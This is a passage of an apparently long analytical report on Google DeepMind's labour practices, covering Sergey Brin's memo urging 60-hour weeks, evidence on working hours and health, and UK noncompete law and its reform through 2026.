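Another few million dollars may matter little to people who are already rich. One OpenAI researcher who rejected an offer from Zuckerberg told The Information that many early employees were financially independent and that taxes would take half of a $25 million offer. Noam Shazeer reportedly earned hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal that brought him back to Google in 2024, and he left again less than two years later. Kahn doubted that money was the main reason Shazeer left, or the main reason John Jumper, a Nobel Prize-winning DeepMind scientist, joined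 Anthropic the same week. But neither man had publicly explained his decision, and both could expect much larger fortunes if their new employers went public.

Meta's experience also suggests that high pay isn't always enough to keep people. Axios reported that several of its prized recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. They probably gave up unvested stock, unless their new employers replaced it. Axios reported in the same article that top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to choose a technical approach.

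According to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*, Hassabis told an audience in June 2026 that Google had the "biggest and broadest research bench" of any laboratory and won its fair share of the best people. Google can also offer a great deal of computing power, but a researcher has to compete for it with thousands of colleagues and with Google's other products. A smaller laboratory might have fewer chips and still promise an individual researcher more of them.

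Jennifer Chatman, who studies organizational culture at the University of California, Berkeley, told MacLellan that culture can't make up for low pay, but that competitive pay lets people think about whether they fit in. This seems to match the evidence from Google, where grants could remove one reason to leave and probably delayed some departures, but did nothing about a researcher's workload. Employees told Nolan in 2026 that the bonuses hadn't been enough to offset burnout.

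## February 2025: Brin's memo on 60-hour weeks

On 26 February 2025, while Google was paying some researchers more to stay, Brin sent the people building Gemini a memo asking them to work longer hours. The New York Times reported on it that week. Most of the coverage focused on one line recommending a 60-hour week.

The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* printed the memo in full and reported that it went to hundreds of employees. They were a small part of a unit of several thousand. Brin began by noting that Google DeepMind and the Gemini program were two years old and had much to be proud of. But competition had "accelerated immensely", he wrote, and "the final race to AGI is afoot." He thought Google had everything it needed to win if it would "turbocharge" its efforts. Hassabis had also asked for speed in 2023, but he hadn't mentioned a race,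 and Pichai had disliked the word "race". Brin gave the race as his reason for the nine short points that followed, only one of which was about hours.

### What Brin asked for

Brin wrote that "about 60 hours a week is the sweet spot of productivity." He based this on his own experience and offered no data. He warned that some people who worked much more than that burned out or lost their creativity. He also wrote that a number of employees worked less than 60 hours, and a few did "the bare minimum to get by". He called this last group unproductive and said they could be highly demoralizing to everyone else.

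Some readers thought Brin was criticizing anyone who worked standard hours, and heise online's *Sweet spot* reported that he apparently considered such people unproductive. He aimed the remark at the few who did the minimum, but he never said how many hours that was, so an engineer who worked 40 could reasonably wonder whether it applied to them.

A 60-hour week means 12 hours a day from Monday to Friday, or ten hours a day from Monday to Saturday. In *A 60-hour week to ramp up AI development?*, Kelly compares Brin's number with Gallup figures showing that employees in the United States worked an average of 42.9 hours a week in 2024.

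Brin also recommended being in the office "at least every week day". He argued that people communicate far better in person and need to sit near others who work on the same thing. He wanted as few reporting lines as possible between countries, cities and even buildings. The advice on reporting lines could matter more to employees in London than the advice on attendance, since a team with a manager in California can only follow it if the manager, the team or the work moves. Oversight of Gemini later moved to California, though nothing public connects that decision to the memo.

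Brin's first point was that the models' ability to write code mattered most, because he expected AGI to arrive through a "takeoff", in which AI improves itself, at first probably with a lot of human help. That ability had to extend to Google's own code. He wanted staff to become the most efficient programmers and AI scientists in the world by using Google's AI. Google's rule against writing code with Gemini had made this harder, and Brin fought to remove it.

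The other points were practical:

- Brin wanted clear responsibilities, and groups whose managers and technical leaders worked together.
- He preferred simple methods. If a well-written instruction could get a model to do something, nobody should train a separate model for it.
- Every test, data source and dashboard had to work properly.
- Internal tools had to be faster. Nobody should wait 20 minutes to run a little code on Borg, the system that distributes work across Google's computers.
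- Researchers should try many ideas in small experiments and enlarge the ones that worked. He thought that too much work at large scale led to minor tweaks and to models that did well mainly on the tests.

Several of these would save time. An engineer who runs a short program six times a day and waits 20 minutes for each run spends ten hours a week waiting, which is half the difference between a 40-hour week and a 60-hour one. People can do other things while they wait, so the loss is smaller than that, but faster tools would give Google some of what Brin wanted without longer hours.

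### Filters and "nanny products"

Brin's last point was headed "No punting". A chatbot punts when it avoids answering a question. He complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", and said that the company couldn't keep building "nanny products" and had to trust its users.

The full text of the memo contains both these lines and the passage on the 60-hour week. It matches the Times's quotations, as Fortune and other outlets reproduced them, almost word for word. PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* also places both passages in one memo, but it relied on The Verge, so it isn't independent confirmation.

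The Verge interpreted the passage as an attempt to remove Gemini's guardrails and recalled that Brin had attended President Trump's inauguration the month before. His objection to filters predated the election, since he had called Google "too timid" with its chatbots in September 2024. He didn't say in the memo which filters he wanted to remove, or distinguish those that block harmless questions from those that block dangerous instructions.

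### Google's attendance rule stays at three days

The memo didn't change Google's requirement that employees be in the office at least three days a week, according to Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*. Brin wrote "I recommend", set no deadline and threatened no penalty. He held no executive post, and Hassabis ran the unit. A Google spokeswoman declined to comment to the Times, Davis (2025) reported in *Google Cofounder Sergey Brin Thinks Gemini Employees Should Be Working ’60 Hours’*.

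Google tightened its attendance rules over the following months, mostly for remote workers. In April 2025 it told some of them to come in three days a week or risk their jobs. Fortune reported that those in one unit, Google Technical Services, could have their relocation costs paid once if they moved to within 50 miles of an office. A spokesperson said individual teams had made these demands and there was no blanket policy, according to ITPro's *Google tells some remote workers to return to the office*.

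By August, Google had said that some teams would have to come in more often, but it wouldn't tell Ma which ones. In October it restricted an allowance that let employees work from anywhere for up to four weeks a year. One day away would now use up a week of it, according to an internal document described by Fortune (2025). Tech.co's *Google Follows Microsoft with Harsher Remote Work Restrictions* reported that Google still had no plans to change the three-day rule.

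If the unnamed teams included Gemini's, Brin's advice may have become a requirement for some of its recipients. Otherwise, these changes look more like part of a wider return to the office than a response to the race to AGI. Amazon, AT&T and JPMorgan Chase had told employees to come in five days a week, and Trump had ordered federal workers to do the same. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had blamed remote work for the company's slow progress in AI, though he later backtracked.

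### What managers and staff did

There is no public evidence that managers enforced the 60 hours, recorded who worked them or punished anyone who didn't. Google has also not published figures showing whether hours rose after February 2025.

Brin's first point, that code mattered most, apparently had limited effect. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan in August 2026 that a new Gemini model was late because the company had failed to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, a few months after the memo. If Google's managers could neglect Brin's first point, they probably didn't treat the rest of the memo as orders either.

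But people at DeepMind were working long hours later that year. "Everyone is working all the time," Madhavi Sewak, a DeepMind researcher, told The Wall Street Journal in October 2025. She described extremely intense work with no natural stopping point, according to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*. Many of the researchers the Journal interviewed at Google and other companies said the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they also repeatedly said they had chosen it. Sewak said she knew she was competing against time and didn't want to leave any of her good ideas unexplored.

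The engineer who told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks also said that "telling people to work 60-hour weeks constantly" usually doesn't work well and that people burn out. The number matches Brin's, and the complaint suggests that staff still felt pressure to reach it 18 months later. The complaint doesn't show whether a manager had repeated the advice or the engineer remembered it from the memo.

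Amin Shali, a former Google employee, told the BBC that his sleep and health had improved after he left a job focused on AI, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks*. This is one person's experience, and hours aren't the only possible cause. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), some employees attributed burnout to being one step behind competitors, and another described "emotional burnout" from opposing Google's contract with the Pentagon, problems that a shorter week would have done little to solve.

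### Whether 60 hours is a "sweet spot"

Brin's claim could mean that people produce the most per hour in a 60-hour week, which is very unlikely, or that they produce the most in total, which is possible. Even if total output is highest at 60 hours, the last 20 hours could add a lot or only a little.

Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, models a worker's output as hours worked (H) multiplied by average output per hour (E), or L = E × H. If E is constant, 50% more hours produce 50% more output. But people get tired, so E may fall as H rises. In one of his versions, E falls in a straight line, E = a₀ + a₁H, where a₁ is negative. Output is then L = a₀H + a₁H², which rises ever more slowly, peaks and then declines.

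The figures below are invented, based on the assumptions that a rested person produces one unit an hour and that each hour added to the week lowers average hourly output by a fixed amount.

| Fall in average output for each hour added | Output in 40 hours | Output in 60 hours | Gain from 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| 0.005 units | 32 | 42 | 31% |
| 0.0083 units | 26.7 | 30 | 12.5% |
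| 0.01 units | 24 | 24 | None |

In the third row, total output peaks at 60 hours a week, so Brin would be right on that measure. But a person who worked 60 hours instead of 40 would put in 50% more time and produce only 12.5% more.

Pencavel, an economist at Stanford, used records from British munitions factories in the First World War to test how output depends on working hours. The government had suspended its limits on working time, and some men worked over 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up a committee to study fatigue, and its investigators recorded workers' hours and output. Most of the workers were women, and most earned piece rates, so the factories already had a good measure of each worker's output. The investigators counted only hours actually worked, excluding meals, sickness and interruptions. In one set of records the working week ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours, far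 wider than economists usually find in modern data.

Pencavel found that output rose in proportion to hours up to a threshold, above which each extra hour added less and less. He put the threshold at 49 hours, according to Soon's *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?*. He chose it partly because 48 hours later became the international standard, but he also tried other thresholds, and 49 fitted the records best. He acknowledged that he had few observations and that readers might consider the research "almost anecdotal".

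In January 1916 the wartime committee recommended a weekly maximum of 60 hours for women, boys and girls, and 65 to 67 for men, because it believed shorter weeks would not reduce total output. One of its investigators studied 100 women doing fairly heavy work and judged that they could make as much in 56 hours as in 60. By 1918 the committee thought its own limits were too high. It particularly objected to Sunday work, and concluded that seven days of labor produced only six days' output.

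### From shells to research

The threshold might be higher for researchers than for munitions workers, because research is less physically exhausting and more varied, and some of the time goes to waiting for results. Pencavel thought that it might be higher for other workers. But it could also be lower for researchers, because a tired researcher may start a large training run with a mistake in it and waste weeks of computing time, whereas a tired munitions worker makes fewer shells. Creative work may also depend more on rest, as Brin seemed to accept when he warned about losing creativity.

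Soon also discusses a study of part-time staff, in which output rose by about 0.9 percent for every 1 percent increase in hours, with no threshold. The staff worked too few hours for the study to show what happens between 40 and 60 hours a week. Even so, its result differs from the one for munitions factories, which is a reason not to apply either result to every job.

There is little direct evidence about knowledge workers, mainly because their output is hard to count. John Trougakos, a management professor at the University of Toronto, argues that too much time at work can increase errors and reduce motivation, according to AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025). This is plausible for researchers, but it doesn't establish how many hours are too many. Surveys of software developers mostly measure how they feel. Nearly three-quarters of respondents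 to one survey by the software company JetBrains had experienced burnout at some point in their careers, Kelly reported. Because that figure includes burnout from any cause, at any time, it is weak evidence about 60-hour weeks.

### Stroke and heart disease

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that people who worked at least 55 hours a week had a 35 percent higher risk of stroke than people who worked 35 to 40 hours, according to DW's *Long working hours are a killer, says WHO*. Their risk of dying from ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries restrict the heart's blood supply, was an estimated 17 percent higher.

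UCLA (2021) reported that the organizations combined 22 studies of stroke, with more than 839,000 participants, and 37 studies of heart disease, with more than 768,000, for these estimates. They attributed 745,000 deaths worldwide in 2016 to working at least 55 hours a week: 398,000 from stroke and 347,000 from heart disease. The total had risen 29 percent since 2000, according to PAHO's *Long working hours increasing deaths from heart disease and stroke* (2021).

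Brin's 60 hours fall in the higher-risk group. The percentages are relative, however, and strokes are rare among young adults. If ten in 10,000 people of a certain age had a stroke each year, a 35 percent increase would mean 13 or 14. People who work very long weeks may also differ from others in income, habits or type of job, and researchers can't fully adjust for this. Well-paid engineers with good medical care may face a smaller increase than the average participant. But the employee bears the risk, and a manager who looks only at output won't notice it.

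### The best case for Brin's advice

Kelly suggested that Google might do better to hire more developers, but new developers couldn't quickly replace the few people with experience of large training runs. Another ten hours a week from one of those people may be worth a lot to Google, even if those hours are less productive than the first 40. If being a few weeks ahead of a competitor matters, a modest gain could justify the extra hours.

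Being in one place can also help. Someone who notices a problem in a run at eight in the evening can ask a colleague at the next desk and restart it that night, instead of leaving the chips idle until morning. But this supports having someone present at important moments more than it supports having everybody in the office for 12 hours a day.

Short sprints are easier to defend than a permanent 60-hour week because a team can work very hard for a month before a release and then recover, if the next release doesn't follow immediately. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, returned to the munitions workers and looked at their hours in neighboring weeks. He hypothesized that a long week leaves too little time to recover and that work suffers in the next one. If so, the gain from a sprint is partly offset by lower output in the weeks after it. Brin recommended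 60 hours a week with no end date, so this defense doesn't fit his advice well.

People who choose long hours probably tolerate them better than munitions workers did. Brin, for example, told the All-In podcast in May 2025 that going to the office every day had been "some of the most fun I've had in my life", according to Singju Post. Some Gemini researchers clearly felt the same way. But after a founder with a quarter of the votes recommended 60 hours and criticized those who did the minimum, it became harder to tell who was working late out of enthusiasm. Some employees told The Verge it was ironic that Brin was recommending 12-hour days after he and Page had retired in 2019 and arguably left Google without direction.

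### The 48-hour limit in London

US federal law sets no limit on weekly hours for employees aged 16 or over, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* notes. In Britain, under the Working Time Regulations 1998, an employer may not let a worker average more than 48 hours a week, normally measured over 17 weeks, unless the worker has agreed to opt out.

A London researcher who followed Brin's advice all year would therefore generally have to sign an opt-out. It must be voluntary and in writing, and an employer may not dismiss or penalize someone for refusing. The worker can cancel it with seven days' notice, or up to three months' notice if the agreement requires more. Many British employers offer an opt-out with the contract, when a new recruit may be reluctant to refuse.

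The regulations make an exception for people who set their own hours or whose hours aren't measured, such as senior executives. Google might argue that this covers researchers who come and go as they please, but the argument would be weaker if managers expected 60 hours. The opt-out doesn't affect the rules on rest. Workers are normally entitled to 11 hours off between working days, and someone who works 12 hours and takes an hour for lunch has exactly 11 hours left.

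Because the limit is an average, it allows short periods of longer hours. A researcher in London could work six weeks of 60 hours and eleven of 40 without signing an opt-out, since the average would be 47.1 hours. Replacing one of the 40-hour weeks with a seventh 60-hour week would raise the average to 48.2, just over the limit.

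## Spring 2025: noncompetes and paid leave at DeepMind in London, and whether courts would uphold them

A month after Brin's memo, a public argument began about how hard it was for researchers at Google DeepMind in London to leave. On 26 March 2025, the day after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nando de Freitas posted on X to congratulate the staff on their new models, and then attacked their contracts. He wrote that every week one of them reached out to him "in despair" to ask how to escape notice periods and noncompetes. He called the terms an abuse of power and urged staff not to sign them, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

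De Freitas was a former director at DeepMind and presumably knew its contracts well. But by then he was a vice president of AI at Microsoft, which was recruiting from DeepMind that year and would gain if its recruits could start sooner. He also said the people who wrote to him were asking for jobs. Noncompetes matter most to people who already want to join a rival, so the messages don't show how many of their colleagues minded the terms.

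He advised unhappy employees to approach Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, and Douglas Eck, a senior research director, because he considered both sympathetic, TechSpot reported. Kavukcuoglu now runs the whole unit, so he is in a much better position to change the contracts.

### Six months for many, a year for some

In April 2025 Business Insider published accounts from four unnamed former DeepMind employees, who said the length of a noncompete depended on a person's role and seniority. Six months was common for individual contributors (technical staff who don't manage others), including those working on Gemini. Some senior researchers had a year.

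One of the four asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year? That's forever in AI." Some employees had thought about moving to California, where noncompetes can't be enforced. Others regretted missing out on jobs at startups that couldn't wait months for a new hire. A large company can usually keep a position open for someone it wants, so the restrictions probably did more to keep people out of startups than out of Microsoft.

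Google told Business Insider that its contracts were "in line with market standards" and that it used noncompetes selectively because its work was sensitive. The length of its noncompetes was in line with the market. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically of around six months, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). In a survey of businesses, six months was the most common length, followed by 12 months. Noncompetes are also especially common in Google's industry. In its response to the working paper, the Competition and Markets Authority noted that over 40 percent of workers in information technology and in professional and scientific services believe they have one.

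Outsiders can't check whether Google uses the clauses selectively, because it hasn't disclosed how many employees have them. The wording isn't public either, and there is no known court case over a DeepMind noncompete. Press accounts also conflate noncompetes with garden leave, though only garden leave guarantees a salary. TechRepublic described senior researchers as having a full year of paid garden leave, while TechSpot described noncompetes of up to a year during which some people were on garden leave.

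One former Google employee linked the restrictions to the AI race, comparing it to the space race and saying people felt that a lead of six months or a year could be decisive. But nobody has reported when DeepMind introduced the noncompetes or whether it lengthened them after OpenAI and Microsoft began recruiting, so the agreements are weak evidence of pressure from the race.

According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), some DeepMind staff in November 2026 challenged a separate clause that forbids them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Unlike the noncompetes, that clause doesn't delay a former employee's next job.

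### From resignation to a new job

How long a researcher must wait before joining a competitor depends on whether garden leave counts toward the noncompete. For example, a researcher with three months' notice and a six-month noncompete who resigns on 1 January and starts garden leave that day could join a competitor on 1 July if the leave counts, or on 1 October if it doesn't.

| | Garden leave counts toward the six months | Garden leave doesn't count |
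|---|---|---|
| Employment and salary end | 31 March | 31 March |
| Noncompete after employment | 3 months | 6 months |
| Free to join a competitor | 1 July | 1 October |

The law firm CMS recommends the arrangement in the middle column. Its *Guide to restrictive covenants and garden leave* (2024) explains that a court will want to see that an employer isn't acting unreasonably by keeping someone at home for the whole notice period and then enforcing the full restriction as well. A contract should therefore typically subtract time spent on garden leave from the noncompete. If DeepMind's lawyers followed this common practice, an engineer with a six-month noncompete would wait six months in total.

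In *Dare International Ltd v Stephen Soliman & Anor* (2025), High Court judge Mr Justice Sheldon described a much stricter contract from the energy trading firm Dare. It required two senior traders to give 12 months' notice and then stay away from competitors for another 12, although garden leave could reduce the second period. Dare promised to pay their base salary during the restriction. English law requires employers to pay people on garden leave but, unlike the law in France, Germany and Italy, doesn't require any pay during a noncompete.

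If DeepMind pays its former employees on Dare's terms, they would still lose their stock, and many would live on roughly half their usual income while waiting.

The wait is long compared with the time between Gemini models. Google announced the first Gemini in December 2023, Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 in November 2025. The gaps ranged from ten weeks to ten months and averaged just under six months. Someone who resigned on 1 January 2025 would have missed one main release, Gemini 2.5, whether the wait ended in July or October. A senior researcher who waited the whole year would have missed Gemini 3 too.

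### What English courts require

English courts treat a noncompete as a restraint of trade, which is void unless the employer shows that the clause protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. CMS lists three interests that courts usually accept: relationships with customers, confidential information and a stable workforce. Courts can accept others, but a clause that exists only to deter people from leaving will probably fail.

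Google's public defense fits this test closely, using the terms sensitive work and "legitimate interests". If a company announced that it used noncompetes to keep people away from OpenAI, its former employees could use that statement against it in court. Google's lawyers would have recommended the same words whatever the reason for the clauses, so the defense is weak evidence of why Google wanted them.

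The classic case is Herbert Morris v Saxelby, which the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in 1916. Herbert Morris made lifting machinery. Saxelby, an engineer who had spent his career there, had agreed not to work in the same business anywhere in the United Kingdom or Ireland for seven years after leaving. The Lords refused to enforce this. They held that an employer could protect its trade secrets and its connections with customers, but not itself against competition as such. Saxelby's skill and general knowledge belonged to him, even though he had gained them at his employer's expense.

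A century later the Supreme Court heard Tillman v Egon Zehnder (2019). Mary-Caroline Tillman, a senior consultant at an executive recruitment firm, had a six-month noncompete that barred her from being "engaged, concerned or interested" in a competing business. The court agreed that "interested" would have stopped her from owning even a few shares in a competitor, which was more than the firm needed. But it deleted the words "or interested" and upheld the rest. A court may do this if it can strike out words without adding any and the deletion makes no major difference to the overall effect of the restrictions. A DeepMind researcher therefore can't count on one overly broad word to make a whole noncompete unenforceable.

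Courts have upheld noncompetes of a year, sometimes for people with technical secrets:

- Littlewoods v Harris (1977) concerned an executive who left a mail-order company for its main rival. The Court of Appeal upheld a 12-month restriction. Lord Denning, one of the judges, reasoned that it is hard to draw a line between confidential and ordinary knowledge, and hard to prove that somebody has passed on a secret, so a noncompete may be the only practical protection.
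- In Dyson v Pellerey (2016), an engineer who knew about Dyson's secret plan for an electric car wanted to join Tesla. The Court of Appeal held him to his 12-month noncompete.
- In Boydell v NZP (2023), the Court of Appeal left a temporary order in place against a manager at a maker of pharmaceutical ingredients, who also had a 12-month noncompete. The judge below had first deleted the parts that protected other companies in the group. A temporary order doesn't finally settle whether a clause is valid.

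Courts can reject shorter clauses too. In Quilter v Falconer (2020), the High Court refused to uphold a nine-month noncompete against a financial adviser. The length of a clause matters less than what the employee knows and how long that knowledge stays useful.

### How a court might treat a Gemini researcher

Google would have a strong argument that it needs noncompetes to protect its secrets. Someone who has worked on a large training run may know how Google selected its data, which experiments failed and what it plans for the next model. Google could rely on the duty of confidentiality, but a breach would be very hard to detect. A researcher who has moved to a rival can save a new colleague months of work just by looking doubtful when the colleague proposes an experiment that failed at Google. Lord Denning's reasoning applies well here, and it became stronger as DeepMind limited what its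 researchers could publish, because less of what they knew was public.

Google could also point out that only a few companies compete to build the most advanced AI models. The researcher could still teach, or work in a business that doesn't build large models, and would receive full pay for at least part of the wait.

The researcher's best reply comes from Saxelby's case. Much of what makes people from Gemini valuable to rivals is skill, which an employee may take to a new job. A list of the settings Google used to train Gemini 2.5 is clearly a secret, but a sense that a certain kind of loss curve means trouble probably isn't. Most of a researcher's valuable knowledge falls between these two, and a judge with no background in machine learning would have to decide, with the help of expert witnesses, which of it is secret.

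The pace of AI development also helps the researcher. CMS advises that a shorter restriction is more likely to be reasonable in a fast-moving industry. If Google replaces its main model about every six months, it is hard to argue that a departing engineer's knowledge remains dangerous for a year. The complaint that a year is "forever in AI" supports the researcher's case, because it implies that secrets also age quickly. Google could answer that even a short-lived secret is worth protecting, because a six-month lead can decide who wins. It could add that some knowledge lasts longer than one model. A plan for the next two generations, for instance, could still be useful to a competitor a year later.

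The researcher could also challenge the clause's scope. A noncompete should cover only the competing activities that the employee was involved in. Microsoft has more than 200,000 employees, most of whom do no work that competes with Gemini. A clause that barred an expert on Gemini's pre-training from every job at Microsoft would be easier to challenge than one that barred only pre-training work at a competing laboratory.

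Old contracts are a further problem for Google. A court judges whether a clause was reasonable for the employee's position when they signed it. Someone who joined DeepMind in 2018 to do open-ended research, and moved to Gemini in 2023 without signing anything new, might argue that a year-long noncompete was never justified for the original job. For this reason, CMS recommends updating contracts whenever people are promoted or change roles. De Freitas's advice not to sign would have had some legal value to anyone Google had asked to accept new terms, though they might have missed a promotion by refusing.

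A court would probably uphold a six-month noncompete for an engineer who knew how Google trained its latest model, especially if garden leave shortened it. A year seems much more doubtful for the same engineer. It is easier to defend for the few people who know Google's plans across several teams, but the outcome would depend on the contract's wording, which nobody outside the company has published.

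Most researchers would never get that far. Google would normally start by writing to the former employee, and perhaps to the new employer, to ask for a promise to respect the clause. If the employee refused, Google could ask a court for an interim injunction, a temporary order that keeps the person out of the job until a trial. It would need to show that there is a serious issue to decide, that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, and that the balance of convenience favors an order. Breaking such an order can lead to prison. Because the hearing usually takes place within weeks, and much of a six-month restriction would be over by the time of a full trial, the hearing often settles the matter in practice.

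Losing a noncompete case is expensive, since the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. The trial over Dare's two traders lasted 13 days. A researcher backed by Microsoft or OpenAI could afford such a case, but one who wanted to start a company probably couldn't. Many people obey clauses that a court might reject. In a YouGov survey cited by the Department for Business and Trade, about half of respondents thought their employer was likely or very likely to enforce a noncompete.

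### California's ban and the failed US federal rule

California has refused to enforce nearly all noncompetes since the 19th century, so a colleague in Mountain View with the same job as the London researcher could resign on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday. Google could still sue if the colleague took documents or used its trade secrets.

In 2023 the state extended its ban to cover noncompetes wherever and whenever they were signed. Since January 2024 employers may not try to enforce a void noncompete, and workers can sue those that do. In principle, this seems to offer a Londoner a way out of a noncompete, and it may be one reason some of Business Insider's sources had colleagues who were considering moving.

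If the researcher moves to California, an English court would probably still apply English law to an English contract and could order the researcher to obey the noncompete. Californian judges would be unlikely to help enforce such an order, but a researcher with a house or family in London might not want to ignore it. The Californian law also concerns work after employment ends, so it doesn't clearly cancel a notice period, during which the researcher is still an employee who owes Google loyalty. Most British citizens would also need a work visa, which often takes months and usually ties them to one employer.

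The United States has no nationwide ban on noncompetes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer authority, adopted a rule against most of them in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, about two weeks before it would have taken effect. The FTC gave up its appeal in September 2025 and opened a public inquiry into noncompetes instead. The rule was still unenforceable in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers*, 2026).

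The bill in that headline would protect workers who earn less than a set amount, reportedly $100,000 a year, so it would cover few of the people who build Gemini. Some states have passed their own restrictions since the federal rule failed, many of them for healthcare workers, according to Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails*. Washington State, where Google has large offices, bans noncompetes for employees who earn less than about $123,000. A well-paid AI researcher outside California may therefore face an enforceable noncompete, so the contrast with London applies mostly to California.

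### What noncompetes do to mobility, pay and secrets

Economists broadly agree that noncompetes make people change jobs less often. The Department for Business and Trade describes a 2019 study in which stricter enforcement led employees to stay with their employers, particularly in knowledge-based occupations, and reduced moves to young startups. These findings are consistent with the complaints of DeepMind's former employees.

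The effect on pay is smaller but still negative. A 2021 study found that stricter enforcement lowered earnings by up to 4 percent. Employees who can't credibly threaten to join a competitor have less bargaining power, even if they don't plan to leave. After Austria banned noncompetes for lower-paid workers in 2006, more of those workers moved to better firms and better-paid jobs.

These results may not apply to top AI researchers. Austria's reform affected people with modest wages, and the other estimates are averages across many occupations. A researcher with an offer from Meta in 2025 had more bargaining power than almost any employee in those studies. But a loss of 4 percent of salary is small compared with the pre-IPO shares someone might miss by joining a startup nine months late.

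Employers argue that without noncompetes they would share fewer secrets with their staff and invest less in training them. Some evidence supports the second claim. Another 2019 study found 14 percent more training of certain kinds when a state moved from no enforcement to an average level. At Google, the most valuable training may come from working on a large model run. Managers might hesitate to give that work to a newcomer who could take the lessons to Anthropic the following week, although Google's teams in California have always had to take that risk.

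Research on how noncompetes affect innovation is mixed. Before a court stopped its rule banning noncompetes, the FTC estimated that the ban would lead to 8,500 more new businesses a year, an increase of 2.7 percent, and to 20 to 34 percent more patents. It also estimated that spending on research and development might not change or might fall by as much as 8.1 percent. These forecasts were for the whole economy. More patents don't necessarily mean more inventions, because a company that can no longer rely on noncompetes may patent ideas it would otherwise have kept secret.

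The CMA cites the best-known historical argument, from a 1999 paper by Gilson, that California's ban let ideas spread among Silicon Valley companies and helped them overtake those along Route 128 in Massachusetts. The argument is plausible, but the two regions also differed in their industries, investors and universities, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the law. The ban at least hasn't prevented Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all have their headquarters in California, from making very large investments in secret research.

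The CMA thought that employers could often protect themselves in narrower ways, such as confidentiality agreements, repayment of training costs and paid notice. But it opposed a complete ban because noncompetes were more likely to support innovation in some highly paid jobs, and because people in those jobs could bargain better and afford a short wait.

### British reform from 2020 to late 2026

British governments have considered changing the law on noncompetes for years. In December 2020 the government proposed making them enforceable only if the employer paid the former employee for the whole period, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. After consulting on this, the government announced in May 2023 that it would instead limit noncompetes to three months. It had not passed a law to do so when it lost the July 2024 election.

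The Labour government reopened the question of limiting noncompetes in a working paper in November 2025, seven months after Business Insider's report. It asked for opinions on a time limit, a complete ban, a ban below a certain salary, and a combination of a ban for lower earners with a three-month limit for everyone else. One version of the time limit would allow companies with more than 250 employees three months and smaller ones six, so a startup could restrict its staff for longer than Google could. The government wrote that it had heard noncompetes hold back competition in technology and AI, but it didn't mention DeepMind. The CMA backed the combination in February 2026.

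Pressure from startups then grew. On 29 September 2026, 22 founders and executives, including the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia, signed a letter calling on ministers to ban lengthy post-employment restrictions and curb long notice periods and garden leave, according to *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026). Inherent Labs, an AI startup founded by former DeepMind employees, published the letter, as Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The signatories described a collective action problem in which no company wants to release its own staff while its competitors hold on to theirs. They also had a direct interest, since they wanted to hire from large companies such as Google.

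Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate. He said that the use of noncompetes had "gone too far" and they would no longer be a barrier to hiring for promising startups and growing firms. He gave neither a timetable nor details of the law, according to Ingham (2026) in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. TheCityUK, which represents large financial companies, supported changes but warned against a single rule for every industry. In *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, a note from a set of London barristers, Crane (2026) concluded that the government clearly intended to act but that it wasn't yet clear how.

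The Budget at the end of October did little to clarify the promise for employers, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Courts therefore still use the old test to decide whether DeepMind can enforce its noncompetes.

The choice matters a great deal to people on Gemini. The researcher who resigned on 1 January, with three months on garden leave that don't count toward a six-month noncompete, would be free on these dates:

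| Rule | Free to join a competitor |
|---|---|
| Present law, if a court upholds the clause | 1 October |
| Ban only below a salary that the researcher exceeds | 1 October |
| Three-month limit, alone or combined with such a ban | 1 July |
| Complete ban | 1 April |
| Complete ban, after Google extends notice to nine months | 1 October |

The last row is the outcome the startups feared. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to respond to a ban with more garden leave. Lyon (2026), in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*, reported that some finance and large technology companies already have notice periods of up to 18 months. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would look at long notice periods too. Courts can also refuse to enforce garden leave that is longer than an employer needs.

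Nine months of garden leave would still be better for the researcher than three months followed by an unpaid noncompete, because the salary would continue throughout. The extra cost probably wouldn't change Google's mind. At the average salary of $281,000 that Comprehensive.io reported for top engineers, nine months would cost about $211,000 for each person who left, compared with $70,000 for three. Both sums are far smaller than the packages Google reportedly offered its top researchers.

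## From November 2025 to late 2026: Gemini leads, falls behind, and Brin pushes again

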